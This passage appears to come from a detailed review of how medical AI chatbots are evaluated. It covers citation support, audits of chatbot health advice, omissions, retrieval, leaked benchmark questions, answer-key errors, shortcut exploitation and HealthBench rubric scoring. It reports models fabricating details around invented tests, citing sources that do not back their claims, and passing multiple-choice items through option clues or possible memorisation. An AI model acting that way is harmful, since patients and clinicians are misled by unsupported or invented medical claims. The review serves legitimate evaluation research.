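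The 69.4% support rate for GPT-4 with web search reflects both missing sources and sources that don't back the claims. More than 20% of the model's answers gave no sources, although the prompt asked for them, and every statement in those answers counted as unsupported. If those answers were of average length, roughly 87% of the statements in the other answers had support. Readers can easily see that an answer has no sources, but they have to open a link to find out that the page doesn't back the claim.

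The kind of question also mattered. GPT-4 with web search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to Reddit questions, which were more open-ended and closer to what patients ask.

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the version published a year later, covered seven models and 800 questions. GPT-4o with web search did no better than its predecessor. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o is now several generations old.

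Whether a source supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. A model may state a fact correctly but cite the wrong page, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, from October 2026, separates three questions a reader would need to ask: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the reader intends to do. SourceCheckup covers only the first two, so a link to a small study in mice could pass.

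### Planting one false detail

Models can also elaborate on a falsehood in the prompt. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. The inventions included a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and the "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Physicians checked the vignettes. The researchers counted a fabrication if a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what an abnormal result meant.

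Six models gave a total of 5,400 answers under three conditions: ordinary settings, a warning in the prompt, and the temperature set to zero.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best model | 53% | 23% |

According to Medical Economics (2025), the warning was a one-line note that the input might contain inaccuracies. It more than halved the rate at which GPT-4o accepted invented details, but the model still accepted nearly one in four. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which makes sense if accepting the detail is the model's most likely response.

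The problem persisted in GPT-5, which *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested with the same approach. The software vendor Respan gives the result as 65% for GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt, compared with 53% for GPT-4o.

These percentages show what happens when the premise of a question is wrong. They don't estimate how often a doctor or patient will get a fabricated answer, because every vignette contained a false detail and real questions rarely mention a test that doesn't exist. But other wrong premises are common. Patients misremember the name of a drug or arrive with a mistaken diagnosis. In an example from Draelos and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked about treating "pregnancy sciatica". It accepted the patient's own diagnosis and did not mention that back pain in pregnancy can be a sign of preterm labour.

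### The audits behind the headlines

Two studies of consumer chatbots made the news in 2026. In April, BMJ Group announced an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*, under the headline *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. In June, Penn State reported in *Calling Doctor GPT* that chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy, a result from *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* by Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025). The table lists both alongside the study by Draelos and colleagues. The model versions in Tiller's audit come from PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test*.

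| | Tiller and colleagues | Mingole and colleagues | Draelos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | February 2025 | Autumn 2024 | Almost all September to December 2024 |
| Models | Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-3.5, Grok 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 |
| Questions | 50, put to every chatbot | 212 from 34 participants, each put to one model | 222, put to every chatbot |
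| Raters | Two experts per subject | Nine physicians, one per answer | Fifteen physicians, one per question |
| What counts as a bad answer | It could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm | A score below 3 for validity, on a scale from 0 to 5 | It is worse than a specialist's written answer would be |
| Share of bad answers | 50%, including 20% "highly problematic" | 24% | 22% to 43%, depending on the model |

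So the headlines of 2026 describe models from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 goes back to 2022.

Tiller and colleagues also wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, in areas where it is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. This may have inflated the rate of bad answers, as they acknowledge, so the audit is best read as a stress test. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on the other three. About 49 answers were highly problematic, 40 of them to open-ended questions. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 requests, and none produced a fully accurate reference list.

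Reports of this audit disagree about what its 58% figure for Grok means. BMJ Group's release states that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, while ScienceAlert reports that 58% were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. ScienceAlert's version is almost certainly right, because the release also states that quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, which would be very unlikely if Grok had given 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

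The 24% figure from Penn State has other problems. The questions came from a contest at the university, in which participants could describe real or imagined symptoms and choose their own chatbot. Two thirds of the answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the average mostly reflects that model. GPT-4o did better, with 84.6% of its answers accurate, but it answered only 26 questions. The organisers also offered $1,000 for the submissions that physicians rated most harmful, which gave participants a reason to look for bad answers.

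According to Penn State's release, the error rate was roughly double that of physicians. The physicians in the study graded the chatbots' answers but did not answer the questions themselves, so the physician error rate must come from other research.

Newer audits are narrower. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about injuries to a band of cartilage and ligaments in the wrist. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four each from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, but each gave only 11 answers, so their true error rates on such questions could still be above 20%.

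### Omissions

To measure omissions, someone first has to list what an answer should contain. For the question about a child's fever, a paediatrician might list four points: the dose by weight, no aspirin, the signs of dehydration, and emergency care for a feverish baby under three months. The invented reply covers two of them, so its precision is 100% but its recall is only 50%. This recall score gives the emergency warning no more weight than any other point.

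*A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* used a checklist of this kind in September 2026. For each of 60 questions about painful nerve damage from diabetes, the researchers used treatment guidelines to list six elements an answer should include. Five reviewers then scored 300 answers, and their scores agreed closely, so reviewers with a checklist can grade completeness about as reliably as accuracy. Rubrics build on such checklists by marking safety-critical items separately.

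Draelos and colleagues relied on each physician's judgment instead. The physicians found important information missing from 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers. These differences were not statistically significant, but Llama's answers contained false, outdated or otherwise problematic material more than three times as often as Claude's. A chatbot that makes fewer factual errors may therefore omit as much important information as one that makes more.

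Some of the gaps were serious:

- Llama's advice to the parent of a suicidal child did not include going to the emergency room if the child was actively suicidal.
- Gemini's advice after a miscarriage covered grief and future pregnancies but not the signs that need emergency care.
- Gemini's list of reasons for swollen glands in the neck left out cancer.

Every statement in an answer like the last one could be true, and the patient could still come away falsely reassured.

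The chatbots' most common fault was failing to ask for missing information. They almost always answered straight away, even when good advice depended on something the patient had not mentioned. All four gave a problematic answer to a question about bleeding in pregnancy because they did not ask how far along the pregnancy was, which affects the likely causes. The physicians marked this fault only when it spoiled the answer.

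One physician judged all four answers to each question, so it is unknown how often another physician would have agreed. Doctors leave things out too. In Singhal and colleagues' study, about one in nine of the clinicians' answers did. The two studies used different questions and raters, so comparing them can't show exactly how much worse the chatbots were, but it would be unfair to expect a chatbot never to leave anything out.

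Reducing omissions can increase fabrication, as happened with Med-PaLM's longer answers. Conversely, a model that mentions only what it can prove will fabricate less but may leave out a warning the patient needs. A fabrication rate is therefore hard to interpret without an omission rate.

### What web search and retrieval have changed

In SourceCheckup, web search eliminated most links that led nowhere, but it helped less with the harder problem of citing sources that support the statements.

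Retrieval from a fixed library gives mixed results. Mingole and colleagues connected their four models to textbooks, guidelines and papers from a medical school's curriculum. For each question, a search program added the five closest passages to the prompt. Seven medical professionals and students then compared the new answers with the originals, without knowing which was which. They preferred Gemini's original answer in 136 of 140 cases and Llama's in all six cases, and had no clear preference for either ChatGPT model. Gemini's lopsided result suggests that something in the setup made the answers worse, perhaps passages only loosely related to the question.

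Retrieval works much better when the task is narrow and the right document is obvious. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, from September 2026, had a model check 213 prescriptions. Without reference material, the model made something up in 42 (19.7%), usually wrong dosing advice or a drug interaction that the package insert did not mention. When the researchers supplied the relevant drug information, the number fell to 10 (4.7%). Eight of those 10 errors involved interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs, where the model had to combine information from several inserts.

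Developers are also building claim-by-claim scoring into their products. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, also from September 2026, adds a check of each claim to a retrieval system, because answers based on retrieved documents can still contain false statements. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports that when a system called MedROAD V2 had to verify all its clinical content by web search, fabrications fell from roughly 10% to 3%, but responses took three to five times as long.

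## Leaked questions, wrong answer keys and shortcuts

Exam questions avoid the difficulties of grading written answers, but exam scores can still mislead. The model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may be wrong, or a clue in the question may let the model pick the right answer without understanding the case.

### Looking for leaked questions

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour.

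One way to check whether a model has already seen a question is to show it part of the question and ask for the rest. The invented question about an underactive thyroid has the options methimazole, propranolol, levothyroxine and prednisone. If the tester hides levothyroxine, the correct answer, a model can supply it from medical knowledge. That knowledge is little help if the tester hides prednisone instead, because many other wrong drugs would fit just as well. A model that still names prednisone has probably seen the question.

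*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024) describes a test in which models had to guess a hidden answer option in MedQA questions. GPT-4 guessed it 5.6% of the time and Llama 3 70B 3.1%. In *MedFact* (2025), models including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the first half of Chinese medical texts and wrote continuations, which barely overlapped with the real second halves.

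These low rates are some evidence against leakage, but they don't prove that nothing leaked. According to *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), models fine-tuned on medical question sets regenerated only 14% to 21% of removed answer options. The set-ups differ, but a model can evidently train on a question and still fail to reproduce its answer options. GPT-4's 5.6% makes wholesale memorisation of MedQA unlikely, though GPT-4 may still have seen some of it. The result also doesn't cover models released since.

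*From Small to Large* (November 2026) gives a model all the answer options and asks it to reconstruct the question. The study treats success only as a proxy for memorisation, because the options can reveal the subject. Methimazole and levothyroxine, for example, suggest a question about the thyroid.

Another method compares a model's scores on exams from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If memory explains the scores, they should drop on newer exams. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tried this with English versions of Poland's final exams for medical and dental graduates and found no visible decline on the 2025 and 2026 editions. But Polish examiners reuse questions, so new exams contain some old ones, which makes the comparison less reliable.

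The same team also asked models to pick the original exam question out of several altered copies. From the results, they estimated contamination for Qwen3.5-35B at around 9% for the 2015 exams and around 10% for the 2026 exams. They assumed the 2026 exams were too recent to have leaked, so the 10% estimate is probably noise, and the 9% estimate may be too.

The researchers got more direct evidence by searching the web for 194 questions from the autumn 2023 medical exam and having GPT-5 mini read the best match for each. It judged that 169 of these pages contained the question, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. Many of the others were study sites that hide answers behind a paywall. For the more specialised board exams, the search found no page with both a question and its answer.

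Leakage estimates for other tests can be far higher. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* cites some as high as about 91.8%. It also cites studies in which scores fell after researchers reworded the questions.

Test makers can also keep writing new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can be regenerated when its questions become stale. But every new set of questions needs a new answer key, and even old keys contain mistakes.

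### Errors in the answer key

Clinicians rechecked MedQA's test questions for *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), the paper on Google's medically tuned Med-Gemini models. They looked for missing information, wrong answers in the key and questions where more than one option could be correct.

The clinicians largely agreed on which questions lacked information or had a wrong answer key. Ambiguity was harder to judge, because most MedQA questions ask for the "best" or "most likely" option rather than the only correct one. Even after the researchers removed the clearly faulty questions, raters chose an average of 1.065 options, or roughly one extra option in every 15 ratings.

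Across repeated samples of three-person panels, removing questions with wrong keys had the largest effect on Med-Gemini's score, while removing incomplete or ambiguous questions made no significant difference. A model can often guess what an incomplete question was meant to say, but when the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as an error.

Errors in the answer key limit how high a score can be and still be meaningful. If MedQA's key is wrong on 2% of its 1,273 questions, or about 25, a model that gave the medically correct answer every time would score 1,248, or 98%. To reach 99%, a model would have to agree with at least 12 of the wrong answers, either because it had memorised them or because it shared the mistake. Scores above 98% would therefore be a bad sign, and the ranking of the best models just below 98% would not be very informative. If the key has 25 errors, they could account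 for more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 40 misses.

The Polish study also found outdated answers in the key. A senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one human expert had disagreed with seven AI judges. In three cases (4%), the official answer was inconsistent with current medical knowledge. Disputed answers are more likely than others to involve a wrong key, so the rate across the whole exam is probably lower.

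### Replacing the right answer

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without the knowledge or reasoning that the question is meant to test. Multiple-choice questions allow many shortcuts. Lasik and colleagues cite an experiment in which models received the answer options without the question and still beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases.

Researchers can test how much models depend on recognising a familiar answer by removing that answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. For the other 32, another option was presumably still defensible. Six models then answered both versions in March and April 2025, writing out their reasoning each time.

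| Model | Original, correct out of 68 | Altered, correct out of 68 | Accuracy on the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 83.8% |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 42.6% |

(The paper's text assigns the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o differently. These figures follow its table, which adds up.)

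Bedi and colleagues argue that the medical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that really reasons should do equally well on both. An item from the Polish study, which made the same change, shows why that is only partly true. In paraphrase, the original reads:

> An elderly man with obstructive lung disease has a hernia. It bulges through the back wall of the inguinal canal, above the inguinal ligament and on the inner side of the inferior epigastric vessels. What is this type of hernia called? (A) Oblique inguinal (B) Scrotal (C) Direct inguinal (D) Femoral (E) Spigelian

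The answer is C. A model that associates the back wall of the inguinal canal with direct hernias can choose it without considering the other options. In the altered version, option C becomes "none of the answers is correct" and everything else stays the same. The answer is still C, but the model now has to reject four alternatives:

- An oblique (indirect) hernia starts on the outer side of the vessels.
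- A scrotal hernia has descended into the scrotum, which the case doesn't mention.
- A femoral hernia emerges below the ligament.
- A spigelian hernia comes through the abdominal wall further up, beside the rectus muscle.

A model that picks A may have matched the word "inguinal" without understanding the anatomy. Or, as a student might well do, it may have worked out that the hernia is direct, failed to find that option and picked the closest one, assuming that one of the named hernias had to be right.

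The altered questions may be harder for people too, but neither study gave both versions to doctors, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's 37-point drop is due to a weakness in the model and how much to the extra difficulty. The differences between models are easier to interpret because all six faced the same change. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

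Another gap in the design is that "none" was the correct choice in every altered question, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100%. In the Polish study, a small medical model called MediPhi improved from 33% to 61% on one exam after the change, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to overfitting towards "none". A better test would include questions where "none" is an option but wrong.

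### Four changes to Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues started from an existing collection of Polish medical exams and added over 15,000 questions, mostly from specialist exams for pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. The full set has more than 38,000 questions, and 68% of them suited one of four changes:

- **Multiple statements.** The original lists numbered statements and offers combinations such as "1, 2" or "all of the above". The altered version asks for the numbers of all the true statements.
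- **Multiple answers.** The researchers remove options such as "answers A and B are correct", and the model has to select both.
- **Answer substitution.** "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right option.
- **Open-ended questions.** The options disappear, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges the written answer.

The first change makes partial knowledge less useful. In one question, the first two of three statements about the complications of chemotherapy are true. Someone who knows only that the third is false can narrow the original five options to two and has a one in two chance of guessing correctly. In the altered version, three answers remain possible (1, 2, or both), so the chance falls to one in three.

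These are the results for three of the 21 models on the English version of the medical graduates' exam, before and after each change:

| Model | Multiple statements | Multiple answers | Answer substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% → 63.0% | 82.1% → 51.2% | 89.0% → 57.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% → 48.6% | 69.8% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 14.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% → 13.7% | 66.7% → 24.7% | 76.4% → 14.5% |

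Qwen3.5-122B was the best model overall. Its score fell by about 28 points on the English exams and 31 on the Polish ones across the first three changes. It averaged 63.1% on open-ended questions.

Some of this loss comes from how the models were tested. Where possible, the software allowed them to output only answer letters or statement numbers, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. This probably helps explain why Llama 3.3 70B got only 14% right after answer substitution here but 43% in Bedi and colleagues' study, where it reasoned first. The open-ended scores depend on a judge that had good but imperfect agreement with medical experts (kappa 0.65). The team left out flagship commercial models because of their cost.

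An earlier version of the study's benchmark ended its instructions with the sample answer "Correct answer is B", and models tended to copy the letter. With a simpler prompt and restricted output, Meditron3-70B's average rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. It had previously scored 2.6% on one English exam, far below the 20% expected from guessing, so the format of its answers must have caused most of the problem there.

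### Reordered and extra options

Changing the order of the options is a milder test because it doesn't change the medical content. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, shuffled the options of 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that pair a short text with a medical image. After the shuffling, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9% with the images and fell from 37.7% to 32.0% without them.

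Each change is ten questions or fewer, so either could be due to chance. Other models also did worse without images, which makes a real effect more likely, but only when the models were already guessing. When the models were given the full question, the order of the options did little to lower their scores.

MetaMedQA adds choices such as "I don't know or cannot answer" to MedQA questions. It also includes questions that lack vital information or concern fictional conditions. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) used it to test 77 models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 11.0%, below the 18.7% from random guessing.

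That result is less serious than it sounds, because Merenda and colleagues used only the hardest questions, taken from a subset that fewer than half of earlier systems had answered correctly. Selecting questions that models get wrong lowers scores, whatever the reason for the errors.

### Distracting details and decisive ones

Real patients mention things that don't matter. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on cases with added noise, emotional language or contradictions. Emotional language cut GPT-5's score from 6.53 to 3.98 on the study's own scale, the largest fall among the four models. In 5 of 40 cases with a contradiction, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgment. Judgments about which problem was most urgent held up well in all four models, with about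 5% changing.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a more aggressive test, in which an automated attacker rewrites a case with distracting stories, misleading hints or physiologically impossible facts. Every model was fragile on both MedQA and HealthBench. But the attacker searches for changes that make the model fail, so the results don't measure how often models would fail with ordinary patients.

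A model can also fail by ignoring a detail that does matter. In a case that Merenda and colleagues reprint, a football hits a 22-year-old man in the face, and his lips and tongue swell. Llama 3.3 70B recommended epinephrine, the usual treatment for a severe allergic reaction. But the man has no rash and has had similar episodes before, which points to hereditary angioedema. The best treatment for that among the answer choices is fresh frozen plasma.

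Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026), in *MamaBench*, built a whole benchmark around such details. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and children's health, in the words a patient or parent might use. The second case in each pair changes as little as possible, such as one symptom, its severity or its timing, but enough to change the diagnosis. The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

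BTR = pairs with only the first case right / all pairs with the first case right

Robust accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gets both cases right. The results from July 2026 include:

| Model | First case right | Bias Trap Rate | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the team's retrieval system | 81.6% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |
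| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |

Ordinary retrieval can miss the decisive detail because the two cases are so similar that a search program finds the same passages for both. The team's system searches separately for any detail the first search didn't cover. This reduced the number of pairs on which Claude fell into the "trap" from about 46 to 36.

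Adewuyi and colleagues interpret these failures as fixation, in which a model sticks to its first diagnosis although the facts have changed. But their measure counts any wrong answer to the second case, including a new mistake, so it can't distinguish fixation from other errors. The results for GPT-4o with the team's retrieval system don't look much like fixation either. It got the second case wrong in 36% of pairs, both when it had got the first one right (60 of 167) and when it had got it wrong (18 of 50). Some of these errors could still be due to fixation, because if topic difficulty were the only factor, the model should have missed the second case more often after missing the first.

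Accuracy also drops from single cases to pairs partly because the model must get both cases right. GPT-4o got 77% of the first cases and 64% of the second cases right. It got both right 49% of the time, which is the rate expected if the two results were unrelated.

MamaBench is still harder to pass by luck than a set of single questions, and a model that misses a quarter of the second cases after getting the first ones right is unreliable on fine distinctions. The study had no human comparison, so how a midwife or paediatrician would do is unknown. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the grading. MedARC-QA is an exception among the altered or deliberately misleading tests because models were compared with physicians on it. Its questions lead the reader towards a familiar but wrong pattern, and Merenda and colleagues report that models did worse than physicians.

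### Answering without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues at Microsoft tested models on image-based multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*, first with the images and then without them. The paper became widely known when *Nature Medicine* published it in June 2026, but the figures here come from the September 2025 preprint.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
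|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

The small drops on JAMA mean that a high score there is poor evidence that a model can read medical images. The models didn't necessarily cheat, because a doctor wouldn't need the picture either if the text described the patient well enough.

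Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer the 175 NEJM questions from the shuffling test without the image. Some consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the image, compared with 20% for random guessing. It may have memorised published questions or favoured diagnoses that are often correct.

When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, so it had been using clues in the original set of options. With the original options, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually declined to answer. Declining was the most sensible response to a missing image, but it was marked as wrong.

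For another 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

The models were also old by the time the paper came out. In a post about it on 26 June, the physician Topol (2026) named GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that such models are "not ready", but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were already available. The age of the tested models is a fair objection to applying the results to newer ones, and the preprint found that newer generations did better under stress, though it described the gains as modest. The benchmarks are still flawed, because a question that GPT-5 could answer without its image is also a poor test of a newer model's image reading.

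### An audit of 56 benchmarks

Few test makers check for any of these problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, data, scoring, validity and upkeep, and applies it to 56 medical benchmarks. A language model proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion, and three researchers with experience in clinical computing corrected the scores.

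| What was missing | Benchmarks, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| A test of how models handle uncertainty | 51 |
| A test of robustness, such as altered questions | 50 |
| Any attempt to address contamination | 49 |
| A clear maintenance plan | 45 |
| Sufficiently diverse or representative data | 37 |
| A public channel for feedback | 35 |
| A clear data audit or expert review | 31 |
| Any assessment of the model's reasoning | 27 |

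Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Test makers can add a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers find the benchmark and exclude it from their training data. A feedback channel would let doctors report wrong answers, and a maintenance plan would make someone responsible for correcting them.

A missing item is not always a defect. A test of basic medical knowledge may not need to assess reasoning, and another benchmark can test robustness using the same questions, as Bedi and colleagues did with MedQA. Also, because the audit relied on published papers, code and websites, a benchmark could get full marks for validated answers if these materials described an expert review, even if the experts had missed errors like those in MedQA's key.

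## Grading free-text answers with rubrics and model judges

Free-text questions prevent most of the shortcuts that models can take in multiple-choice tests, but someone has to mark the answers. Clinicians marked Med-PaLM's answers, but their time is scarce and expensive, so researchers have automated the marking. They first did this by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and later by having a language model mark answers against a list of criteria.

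### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how much text an answer shares with an expert's reference answer. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, precision is the same length divided by the length of the answer, and F1 combines the two.

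Suppose the reference is "Do not give aspirin to a child with a fever", which has ten words. Two invented answers score as follows:

- "Give aspirin to a child with a fever" shares eight words with the reference, in order. Its recall is 8/10, its precision 8/8 and its F1 0.89.
- "Avoid aspirin in feverish children" shares only the word "aspirin". Its recall is 1/10, its precision 1/5 and its F1 0.13.

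The dangerous answer gets almost full marks, while the safe one gets almost none. The results are less extreme for longer answers, but a missing "not" or a wrong dose still hardly changes the score.

A benchmark's name can make this weakness easy to miss. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) gives the example of DR.BENCH, which presents its six tasks as diagnostic reasoning but scores them with measures such as ROUGE-L.

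### How HealthBench works

A rubric avoids the problem by listing what a good answer should contain, in any wording. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. The model receives a conversation and tries to write the best possible response to the user's last message (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

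HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric, and together the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and whether the model followed instructions.

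A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful. A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each one. The score is

score = points for all criteria met, including penalties / total of the positive points

Suppose a parent asks about a fever in an eight-week-old baby, and the rubric has four criteria. (This rubric is invented and shorter than most.)

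| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get emergency care now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Lists other danger signs, such as poor feeding | +5 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −8 | Yes | −8 |

An answer "meets" a penalty criterion by doing the harmful thing. The total is 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 out of a possible 18, or 28%. Without the ibuprofen, the same answer would have scored 13/18, or 72%.

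Penalties can exceed the points earned, but the published scale runs only from 0 to 1, as TechRound notes.

### HealthBench scores since the launch

OpenAI's o3 was the best model at the launch, with 60% overall and 32% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations. A third version, HealthBench Consensus, uses only 34 important criteria that more than one physician had validated. OpenAI published these scores for its own models in August 2025:

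| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 57.6% | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o probably scored zero on the Hard subset because its penalties cancelled out its points. It's unlikely to have met no criteria at all, since it scored 88.7% on the Consensus version. The three columns differ so much that a "HealthBench score" means little without the name of the version.

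OpenAI published newer scores in its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* lists three results from that report, between 55.8 and 57.0 after an adjustment for length. On the Hard subset, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 33.1, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Hard*. Before the adjustment, it scored 31.1, well below the 46.2% that GPT-5 had reached ten months earlier.

OpenAI's models may have scored lower for reasons other than worse health advice. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged only 1,751 characters, and a shorter reply has fewer chances to earn points. OpenAI may also have changed the judge or its instructions. Scores from other teams are no easier to compare. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 on a sample of 500 HealthBench items in the NYU study of clinical tools.

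OpenAI also compared its models with physicians. In September 2024, physicians who wrote their own answers scored lowest, and those who edited a model's answer improved it. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports. Doctors rarely give advice in long typed messages, though, and they may leave out details that earn rubric points. In this comparison, the models were better at writing this kind of answer, which is a narrower skill than looking after patients.

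### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for clinicians' questions. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations by physicians down to 525.

OpenAI made the selection difficult on purpose. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were looking for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch scores:

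| Who or what wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The choice of questions worked against the models, because nobody searched for questions that physicians would get wrong. The format probably favoured the models, because physicians lost points for leaving out things they considered too obvious to write down. The penalty for long answers doesn't make up for this. It takes off 1.47 points for every 500 characters over 2,000, so a 3,000-character answer loses about 2.9 points.

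These scores are not the percentage of answers that are safe to use. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had doctors test it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and the doctors rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The score of 59.0 is much lower because the questions are harder and an answer must do more than avoid errors to score well on the rubrics.

OpenAI still uses the original benchmark too. Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, covers HealthBench and a separate test, MentalHealthBench.

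### MedHELM

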